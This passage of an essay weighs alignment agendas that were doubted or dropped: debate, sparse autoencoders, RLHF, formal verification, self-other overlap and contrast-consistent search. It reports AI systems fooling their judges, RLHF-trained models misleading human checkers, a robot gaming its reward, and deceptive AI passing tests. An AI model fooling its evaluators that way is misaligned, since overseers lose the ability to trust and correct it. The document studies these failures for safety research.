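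The strongest experimental result for debate so far comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, a critic also wrote the judge a short objection. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, a rough ceiling, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic as training continued, but fell without it.

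The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials its objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this, though it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with debaters fooling the judge unless developers add a restriction like this.

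Results with human judges are more modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer.

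An accuracy of 57.6% is still close to the 50% that guessing would give and far below the reliability that Barnes asked for. AI judges were less consistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI reported that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

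Neither experiment tests obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues' debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each, and Kenton and colleagues' critic made a single objection, so nobody had to search a huge argument for a hidden flaw. The experiments show that debate can help when one side can find the error, which the agenda's critics never denied.

Barnes and Christiano gave a reason to doubt debate that was precise enough for later work to check. That work confirmed the problem for a large class of arguments and found a way round it only for stable ones, so it has not shown that debate's critics were wrong. Anyone who concluded in 2020 that no form of recursive debate could help debaters with realistic computing power would have been mistaken, but Barnes and Christiano did not claim that. They said that they had no fix, and others produced a partial one several years later.

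### How sparse autoencoders split up a model's activity

The case against sparse autoencoders came from measurements of how useful they were. As a language model reads text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. The model deals with far more concepts than that and seems to store them as overlapping patterns across the list, rather than one per number.

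A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used 65,536 features for Llama-3.1-8B. Training typically minimises a quantity such as:

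loss = rebuilding error + λ × number of active features

The second term pushes the network to use only a few features for any given text, and λ sets how hard it pushes. If a feature is active only in texts about baseball, it probably represents baseball. Researchers usually have another language model read the texts that activate a feature and label the feature.

Researchers can test a feature's label by turning the feature up and seeing what the model writes. Jørgensen and Hansen did this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) with a "China" feature in Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google. When asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City in Beijing.

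Sparse autoencoders appealed to safety researchers because they might reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as a feature for deceiving the user. Some researchers hoped for a complete list of the concepts in a model, which they could check for anything dangerous. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so it is hard to know how close an autoencoder comes to that goal.

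### DeepMind's test against linear probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful on tasks where success could be measured without them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced on the Alignment Forum that the results had led the team to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

Their main task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including those disguised with jailbreak prompts. The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights fitted to examples labelled harmful or harmless. The team fitted its detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 similar ones and 3,850 from different sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

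They scored each detector by how often it rated a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the examples it was fitted to and the similar ones, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

No detector built from a single feature matched this. Detectors that combined five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but did worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, that a few clean concepts would carry over to new situations better than a probe that could draw on every quirk of the data. Rebuilding the activations also lost some information. A linear probe fitted to the rebuilt activations scored about 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests than one fitted to the originals.

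Sparse autoencoder features did help the team find a flaw in the data. The harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues admit that this made the comparison slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, but think they could probably have found the flaw another way.

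### The other failures DeepMind weighed

Smith and colleagues wrote that these results were not enough on their own to change direction. Other groups had found that sparse autoencoders rarely beat ordinary probes across a wide range of datasets, did poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and were worse than linear probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. The features also had known faults. Some concepts had no feature, and some features did not activate on texts that matched their labels.

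One of the results they cited was about steering models by altering their activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make two Gemma 2 models bring 500 different concepts into their answers. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts, using the same measure as DeepMind:

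| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, using existing labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, choosing the feature from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

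The last two rows show how much the results depended on the labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept, detection improved greatly, but steering did not. They suggested that the low scores were at least partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

DeepMind's team thought that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field, that researchers had probably put too much effort into them, and that its own time would be better spent on other questions, such as how training changes a model. It did not call the method useless or tell everyone else to stop, and it would consider returning if someone made real progress on the main faults. The team also acknowledged how hard it is to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

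### Was it the right test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from its comparison. According to Marks, even a sparse autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors than a linear probe. The experiment tested whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not how well the autoencoder splits activity into concepts. If a simple method is enough for a task, that is a reason to think interpretability in general is less necessary for that task, not a reason to single out sparse autoencoders.

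Marks also thought the field had chosen its test tasks badly. A linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is trained to detect, and Marks expected interpretability to be most valuable when nobody can collect such examples. For instance, it may be hard to find data that separates a model saying what it believes from one saying what it thinks the user believes.

In earlier work, Marks and colleagues used features to remove a model's reliance on gender when it guessed people's occupations from their biographies, without any examples that separated gender from occupation. Marks acknowledged that the result was less impressive because deleting gendered words was later found to work well too.

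A member of DeepMind's team replied that detecting harmful requests is a task people care about, so losing to a linear probe still counted against sparse autoencoders. A narrow loss would have been acceptable, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the features had missed the right concepts. Smith and colleagues did concede part of Marks's point, saying that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should have won.

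Marks seems right that the comparison provides little evidence about the most ambitious uses. But DeepMind did not base its decision on that comparison alone, and after many people had worked on the method for years, its supporters should have been able to name a few important tasks where it clearly beat the alternatives.

Anthropic continued this kind of work. Around the time of DeepMind's announcement, it published research using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and help trace how a model reaches an answer. A DeepMind researcher praised that work, partly because the researchers no longer assumed that the features were the model's true concepts.

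### Better labels and better steering

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported that much of the poor steering in *AxBench* came from the labels. They took posts that users had tagged by topic on eleven Stack Exchange forums, covering subjects from cooking to physics. For each tag, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched the posts with that tag. They then removed features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches from the rest.

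They tested these features on Gemma-2-9b-it at layers 17 and 32. For several of the forums, steering roughly matched the LoRA baseline in *AxBench*, which had scored 0.602 and 0.580 on that model at two nearby layers. The sparse autoencoders in *AxBench* had scored only 0.191 and 0.140 at those same layers. Prompting still did better than steering, and the method did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

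The comparison with LoRA is less impressive than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from *AxBench* and did not run LoRA on their own topics. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches between features and tags, while *AxBench* sampled from the existing labels. The result shows that some features can steer a model well, but not how many can or whether someone who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it.

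Their better evidence concerns the labels. When outputs were rated for including the concept, steering with the new labels came close to prompting, while steering with the old labels was far behind. If turning up a feature reliably makes the model write about baseball, the "baseball" label is probably right, and accurate labels matter to anyone who wants to read a model's activity. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for everyday products, and describe it as a kind of "controlled damage" to the model.

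Morise's work at the Japanese company Ricoh is a further sign that sparse autoencoders still attract researchers outside the big laboratories. Morise steered models towards one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or about alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, steering beat asking for the right kind of question in the prompt for five of the seven kinds. However, steering had an advantage because its score was the best from many steering strengths. The method also combines many features without requiring people to understand them, so its success is weak evidence that the features make a model easier to understand.

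Sparse autoencoders have a stronger claim to vindication than debate on one narrow point. One of DeepMind's reasons for its decision, the steering result, now looks at least partly like a consequence of bad labels. This doesn't overturn the decision, because the other results still stand, including the one on detecting deception, and the improved steering results are only loosely connected to the original aim of finding dangerous behaviour that nobody knew to look for.

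### Flaws in theory and failures in measurement

The objection to debate started as an observation about people and became a mathematical problem. In that form, greater capability alone won't overcome it, because a more capable model will face an opponent that can construct harder arguments. Researchers could also see exactly what a repair had to do. The objection's weakness is that nobody knows how often real debates would run into the problem, and this can't be worked out from a proof about idealised debaters.

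The measurements of sparse autoencoders show what happened on real tasks, but only with particular models, features and labels, and any of these can change. Palmer's study of ulcers missed the bacteria because he used a stain that hid them, and bad labels may similarly have hidden some of what sparse autoencoders could do. The failures that DeepMind weighed were also not fully independent. Its own experiments and *AxBench* both used Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that DeepMind had released, so a fault in that set could have produced disappointing results in both.

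Critics who raise a theoretical objection should therefore say which versions of an agenda it covers, and those who report negative results should say what change in the method would justify testing it again. Barnes and Christiano's report largely specified the scope of its objection, since it described an unsolved problem in a particular kind of debate. DeepMind's team said what might lead it to resume work on sparse autoencoders.

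### What a complete stop would have cost

Debate has not produced a working method for controlling superhuman AI. But if everyone had abandoned it in December 2020, the field would not have the protocols for stable arguments, the proof of their limits, or the evidence that a critic can keep a model from fooling its judge. Even a partial and slightly faulty repair to the problem took four and a half years. If researchers had stopped in December 2020 and started again today, the same work at the same pace would finish in mid-2031. As in Zollman's model, nobody would have been producing the evidence that could have changed people's minds in the meantime.

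Continuing to work on debate was also fairly safe. The theoretical papers came from teams of three to six people, and none of the papers led a company to release a dangerous system because it trusted debate. The risk will grow if developers begin training their main models with debate, because they may then rely on it before anyone has measured how often obfuscated arguments arise.

Stopping all work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 would have done less harm so far. Linear probes were better at the detection task, and prompting was better at most steering. The main loss would have been a chance to find unexpected problems, which probes cannot find because somebody has to decide in advance what a probe should detect. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding such problems, but attributed most of the rest to cases where nobody has the labelled examples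 that a probe needs.

Stopping work on sparse autoencoders would also have been easy to reverse. Jørgensen and Hansen used autoencoders that DeepMind had already published, and could run the whole experiment for most forums within a day on a single high-end computer. A funder can take more risk in dropping an agenda when the tools remain public and a small team can test it again with few resources. Debate would have been harder to restart because it depended largely on a few theorists who understood the problem and still wanted to solve it.

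## Agendas dismissed or neglected, then revived

Debate and sparse autoencoders both had many supporters when the bad results came out. Some other agendas had far fewer at first, because researchers thought they were impractical or hardly considered them, and began to look promising only later. If critics do reject good ideas, these agendas are likely to include examples. But researchers usually have several doubts about an agenda, and a success can resolve only one of them.

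### Training from human feedback

It is easy to recognise a helpful answer but very hard to write a rule that defines one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round this by learning from people's choices:

1. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
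3. They adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

The reward model usually turns scores into predictions with this formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 95% of the time if it leads by three. After training, the reward model can grade millions of answers that nobody has read.

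Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and began working on it full time at OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Another objection was that RLHF misses the real problem because it rewards answers for looking good to people rather than for being good. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* argues that a model learns to do whatever makes people press the "approve" button, "even if that means deceiving you".

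Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needed less human time than skeptics had expected. In 2017, Christiano and his colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Applying the method to language models was harder. An early prototype in mid-2017 looked unpromising, and Christiano says his schedule for the next stage was about 2.5 times too optimistic. In 2022, though, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, and other large developers adopted the method.

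The doubt about deception has held up much better. One of the 2017 experiments rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball. Instead, the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked to the human judges as if it was holding the ball.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found a similar effect in language models. People had three to ten minutes to check each answer. After RLHF, the models persuaded people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks. Google DeepMind's 2026 debate experiments found the same effect when an AI judged answers without a critic's help. Developers can make the judges more careful, but a more capable model can find subtler ways to fool them.

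Human feedback therefore counts as vindicated against the charge that it was impractical, though the best account of that charge comes from the method's leading advocate, writing after it had succeeded, and people tend to remember their critics as more dismissive than they were. Christiano never offered basic RLHF as a complete solution. He wanted a working first version on which researchers could build harder methods such as amplification and debate, and they did build on it. But some critics correctly predicted that RLHF would teach models to please their judges, and nobody has shown that the harder methods will fix this.

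### Whether human feedback sped up AI

A successful alignment method can still do harm by making AI more useful and attracting money to it. Christiano rejected this charge against RLHF. He argued that RLHF was only a small part of what made AI profitable, that imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF without his work. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt jump later. His "wild guess" was that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

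Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit, since GPT-3 had come out long before without a similar effect. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, the easy access and a better underlying model. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly at launch that he called it economically unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but this was largely an outsider's guess.

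Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it, and Christiano accepted that figure. Christiano then estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards building AGI and that a race between Microsoft and Google could make things worse. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be four to eight weeks.

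Comparing these weeks with the benefits requires an estimate of how much a week of preparation matters. Suppose an extra year would raise the baseline chance of a good outcome, q, by five percentage points. Losing four to eight weeks would then lower q by about 0.4 to 0.8 points, and losing a few days would lower it by about 0.05. Losing a few days hardly matters, but losing four to eight weeks would cancel the whole gain from the invented agenda in the earlier examples, which was 0.4 points at a q of 50%. RLHF has probably had larger benefits than that, but nobody has measured them either.

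Christiano's best defence, that companies would have developed RLHF anyway, also reduces the credit that RLHF deserves. If he is right, his team did little harm by developing it early, but also little good. Habryka noticed that some people defended RLHF research by saying it would have happened anyway, while also saying that their own contribution made a difference. These views are compatible if a few years' head start was valuable for safety and not for sales, though that would need to be argued.

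The objection to the work's value that Christiano finds most compelling is that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well with GPT-3 and only started working with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they needed. Researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked with small models. So even if critics were wrong to call the method impractical, a funder who believed them in 2017 might not have lost much.

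### Guaranteed safe AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property, instead of testing it on examples. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a group that included several prominent AI researchers proposed extending this to AI in general. Under their proposal, developers would need three things before running a dangerous system. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The second is a safety specification, which defines the effects that people would accept. The last is a verifier, which produces a proof, checkable by anyone, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

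The guarantee can be probabilistic. A developer might prove only that the chance of breaking the specification is below some limit, or calculate an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power. The world model can be uncertain too, as long as it errs on the side of caution.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a long record without failures proves less than it seems to. They give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails exactly that often would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. To be 95% sure, the testers would need about three million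 miles without a failure, and the result might not hold if traffic conditions changed. A deceptive AI is even harder to test, because it might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for the kind of progress that engineers made with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

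One standard doubt about formal verification was that proofs took too much work. Dafny is a programming language designed to make verification easier. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification*, which its developers wrote in June 2025, reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified program that translates C code into machine code, are eight times as long as CompCert itself, and that this much work limits how much software people verify.

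The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years.

The other doubt was that nobody could write down what to prove. Andrew Dickson argued this at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof applies to symbols, and it holds for the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Engineers used formal methods to check the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover, but they proved only that it was free of certain kinds of errors, not that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software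 accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it is very unlikely to produce anything harmful. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus would do to a person means simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, the most researchers could do was simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

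Some of Dickson's objections address stronger claims than the proposal needs. One commenter pointed out that supporters had also suggested narrower guarantees, such as a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. Dickson also treats the whole field as if everyone in it promised a failure rate of zero. Some supporters do write that way, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept a limit on the probability of failure. However, a narrow guarantee doesn't cover unlisted pathogens, and a limit on the probability of failure still depends on the world model.

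### A sharp fall in the cost of proofs

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification affordable. He argued that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because their mistakes do little damage. A small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

Anthropic and the company Theorem used AI to formally verify software on a large scale in October 2026. They started from existing fuzz tests, which run part of a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Random testing covers almost none of the possible inputs, because the number of different inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, instead wrote proofs that the test programs would finish normally on every input below that size, and a proof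 checker called Rocq checked them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs covering 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs share. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | One kernel | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
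| What the proofs establish | The code does what a detailed specification says it should | The programs don't crash on inputs under 64 megabytes |
| Time | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The comparison exaggerates the saving, because proving that a program never crashes is usually much easier than proving that it does everything it should. The few weeks are also calendar time, not total labor. Anthropic names fifteen people on the project, and if all of them worked on it full time for four weeks, the total would be a little over one person-year, plus Claude's computing. That is still a very large reduction for 123 libraries, and anyone who rejected formal verification in 2024 because people would always have to write the proofs was wrong.

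According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only particular entry points in each library, on a simplified model of one kind of computer, and don't rule out other bugs. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some programs it could not prove safe, so the 239 successes don't show how often an attempt succeeds.

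### The problem of knowing what to prove

When proofs are easy to produce, it matters more that they prove the right thing. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of names but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. To rule out that program, somebody has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same names as the input.

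In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus describe a case where an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to translate some of the company's software into formal mathematics. A couple of short prompts led to sixteen sets of bug fixes. They welcome this, but point out that finding bugs doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing what the mathematical model should include. Their employer, Runtime Verification, specialises in such proofs and has an obvious interest in this argument, but the sorting example shows that the point is sound.

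Avoiding a crash is one of the easiest properties to specify because programmers agree on what a crash is, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using several specifications at once or having an AI learn them. A learned specification might contain the same kind of mistakes as a reward model, and an AI could exploit them in the same way.

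Dickson's objection therefore stands. He agreed that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but expected much less help with describing the world, at least until AI became far more capable than people. A supporter of the proposal accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, arguing that AI systems would soon be much better at mathematics and that people would need stronger defences against more powerful opponents. The supporter was right about the mathematics, but it is not yet clear whether the same progress will produce good world models.

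Formal verification has been partly vindicated. The specific objection about its cost has proved largely wrong, but people had raised it mainly against verifying ordinary software. Critics of guaranteed safe AI relied more on the difficulty of describing the world. The new proofs could still help with AI safety more modestly, by securing the computers that store a model's weights or the software that confines an AI agent. Such work, which Dickson also favours, would add a useful layer of defence but fall far short of proving that the AI itself is safe.

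### AE Studio and self-other overlap

AE Studio is a software consultancy that spends its profits on research, originally on brain-computer interfaces. It had about 150 employees when it set out its plans for alignment in late 2023. It argued that researchers had explored only a small part of a very large range of possible approaches, and that the popular ones might all be stuck. It therefore looked for plausible ideas that most of the field had neglected but never rejected, and offered small prizes for outside suggestions.

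AE Studio's reasoning resembles Philip Kitcher's, in that the first person to work on a weaker idea can add more than the tenth person to work on a stronger one. AE Studio also used its own money, so no review panel could block the work. But an idea may be neglected because several people privately considered it and saw that it wouldn't work, and outsiders can't tell such an idea from one that nobody has considered. AE Studio partly guarded against this by asking experts for criticism.

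AE Studio's first list had ten ideas, including new designs for provably safe AI and lobbying governments to pay for alignment research. Self-other overlap grew out of another idea on the list, which was to study how the brain produces empathy and kindness and build something similar into AI. Neuroscientists have found that some of the same brain areas are active when people feel pain and when they watch someone else in pain. AE Studio's researchers reasoned that deception requires a model to treat its own point of view differently from someone else's, so a model that represents the two more similarly should deceive less.

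They train the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in whom they are about. For example, one might ask which object "you" want, and the other which object "Bob" wants. The model reads both, and the researchers compare its internal activations at a chosen layer:

loss = average squared difference between the two sets of activations

They then adjust the model to make this difference smaller. Nobody has to label any answer as honest or dishonest.

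*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) tested the result with a story about a burglar. The model is told which room contains a valuable object and which contains a cheap one. Bob, who wants to steal the valuable object, asks the model where to go, and an answer counts as deceptive if it sends him to the room with the cheap one.

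| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 2.7% |

The smallest model did no worse on general tasks afterwards, and the other two did slightly worse. The largest model improved most, which is encouraging, but three models from different developers can't establish a trend, and all are small and old by current standards.

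The main difficulty in interpreting these numbers is that the training may have taught the models to confuse Bob with themselves rather than to be honest. If asked where Bob should go, a confused model would name the room it would choose for itself, which happens to be the honest answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases where honesty and confusion lead to different answers. For example, if a model prefers coffee and Bob asks which cupboard has the tea, an honest model would direct him to the tea and a confused one to the coffee.

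The burglar story is also an odd test of alignment, since many people would want an AI to mislead a burglar. The training questions closely resembled the test, so the large improvement doesn't show how the model would behave when it had a reason of its own to deceive someone. Capable agents also need to distinguish themselves from other people for innocent reasons, such as remembering who knows a password, so further training for usefulness might restore the difference that the method removes. The team that proposed the method also made the measurements, so tests by other groups, using deception scenarios the team did not design, would be more informative than another large drop in deception on the burglar story.

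Self-other overlap does not pass the first test for vindication, because no one had stated a judgement against it. AE Studio guessed that others had ignored brain-inspired work partly because they confused borrowing ideas from neuroscience with predicting that AGI would resemble a brain, and partly because most alignment researchers had trained in mathematics and computer science. If AE Studio is right, the field missed an idea because of who its members were, and screening proposals more or less strictly would have made no difference.

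### A simple success that did not last

Contrast-consistent search was praised first and doubted later. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to find out what a model believes, even if its output differs, without using labels for which answers are true. In 2023, Chris Leong listed it among his examples of simple methods that worked better than people expected.

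The method takes a question such as "Is Paris in France?" and gives the model two versions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A simple probe reads the model's activations for each version and produces a probability that it is true, p for "yes" and r for "no". Exactly one of the two answers should be true, so the researchers train the probe to minimise:

loss = (p + r − 1)² + min(p, r)²

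The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second part stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. If p is 0.9 and r is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

In tests on six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. They also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted a model to give wrong answers. People wanted a lie detector that could do this, which explains much of the excitement.

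Alignment researcher Fabien Roger raised early doubts in March 2023, when he reported that on most of the datasets one could find more than twenty completely different probes about as accurate as the one the method had found. This suggested that the method had not located a unique place where the model stores its beliefs.

In December 2023, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a more serious problem. It proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other feature that divides the questions into two groups. Suppose someone adds "banana" to the end of half the questions and "shed" to the rest. A probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for every banana question, and do the reverse for every shed question. Its probabilities for each question add up to one and are never near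 50%, so its loss is zero, even though it has learned only which word comes last.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried this on real models, and the probes often learned the added word instead of the answer. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes could track her opinion instead. The method tends to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. In the original tests, that was often the correct answer, but a developer who wants to catch a lying AI can't rely on that. The model's representation of what people believe might be more prominent than its representation of what it believes itself, and a probe that tracked people's beliefs would have just as low a loss.

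This proof applies to every probe trained only on that loss, not just those in one experiment. It doesn't rule out other ways of reading a model's beliefs. Researchers can add labelled examples, as DeepMind did with the linear probes that outperformed sparse autoencoders, or look for another property that truth has and "banana" lacks. Farquhar and colleagues also offered their experiments as checks for future methods.

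Contrast-consistent search was a recognised failure, but it did little harm. The proof against it came about a year after the first paper, and no company released a model because a probe had classified it as honest. If critics had dismissed the idea in 2022, they would have saved some researchers' time, but the field would not have the checks that came out of the work. But a laboratory that had relied on the method in 2023 could have trusted a lie detector that was detecting something other than lies.

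### How often rejection is mistaken

These four agendas can't show how often rejections are mistaken, because each was chosen for what happened to it later. Even a count of the mistakes among them would depend on what counts as a mistake. Critics had at least two reasons for doubting human feedback and at least two for doubting guaranteed safe AI, and in both cases one reason failed while another held up. A rejection is mistaken only if every reason that would have justified it fails. If a critic has two independent objections, each sufficient by itself and each with a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 9%. Supporters who refute one objection have made progress, but they haven't shown that the agenda works.

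Both of the objections that failed were about cost, which may matter. Developers found a way to use fewer human judgements, and AI made proofs cheaper to write. The surviving objections are about whether the method aims at the right thing, which doesn't change when the work gets cheaper. Two cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence for a general rule, but there is a plausible reason to expect more like them, since the price of computing and of skilled work by AI keeps falling. Someone who rejects an agenda as too expensive could therefore say how cheap it would have to become for them to reconsider.

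A funder could estimate how often rejections are mistakes by choosing thirty rejected proposals at random, paying for a serious attempt at each, and counting how many produce something useful. If none did, the funder could be fairly confident that fewer than about one in ten rejections was a mistake, because a true rate of 10% would produce no successes in thirty only 4% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about three hundred proposals, more than four times the number of agendas in Arb Research's catalogue.

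## Deadlines and automated research

Retrying hundreds of rejected proposals would take years, and alignment researchers may not have that long. If AI systems become too powerful to control before an agenda is finished, it no longer matters whether the agenda would have worked. But AI has begun to do some alignment research, which could let people try far more ideas in the time they have.

### How a deadline cuts both ways

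A deadline here is the date after which a new alignment method comes too late to help. It is a reason to drop fewer agendas, because there may be no time to go back to one dropped by mistake. But it is also a reason to drop slow agendas, which may not finish in time even with full support.

Suppose an agenda would produce a working method after five years of research. If the deadline is three years away, dropping the agenda loses nothing. If the deadline is ten years away, researchers who drop the agenda by mistake can resume it up to five years later and still finish in time. If there is a 20% chance at the end of each year that somebody resumes it, the chance that this happens within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the mistake loses about a third of the agenda's expected value.

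| Deadline | Chance of finishing if work continues | Chance of finishing if people drop it now | Loss from dropping it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 6 years | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| 10 years | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| 20 years | 100% | 96% | 4 points |

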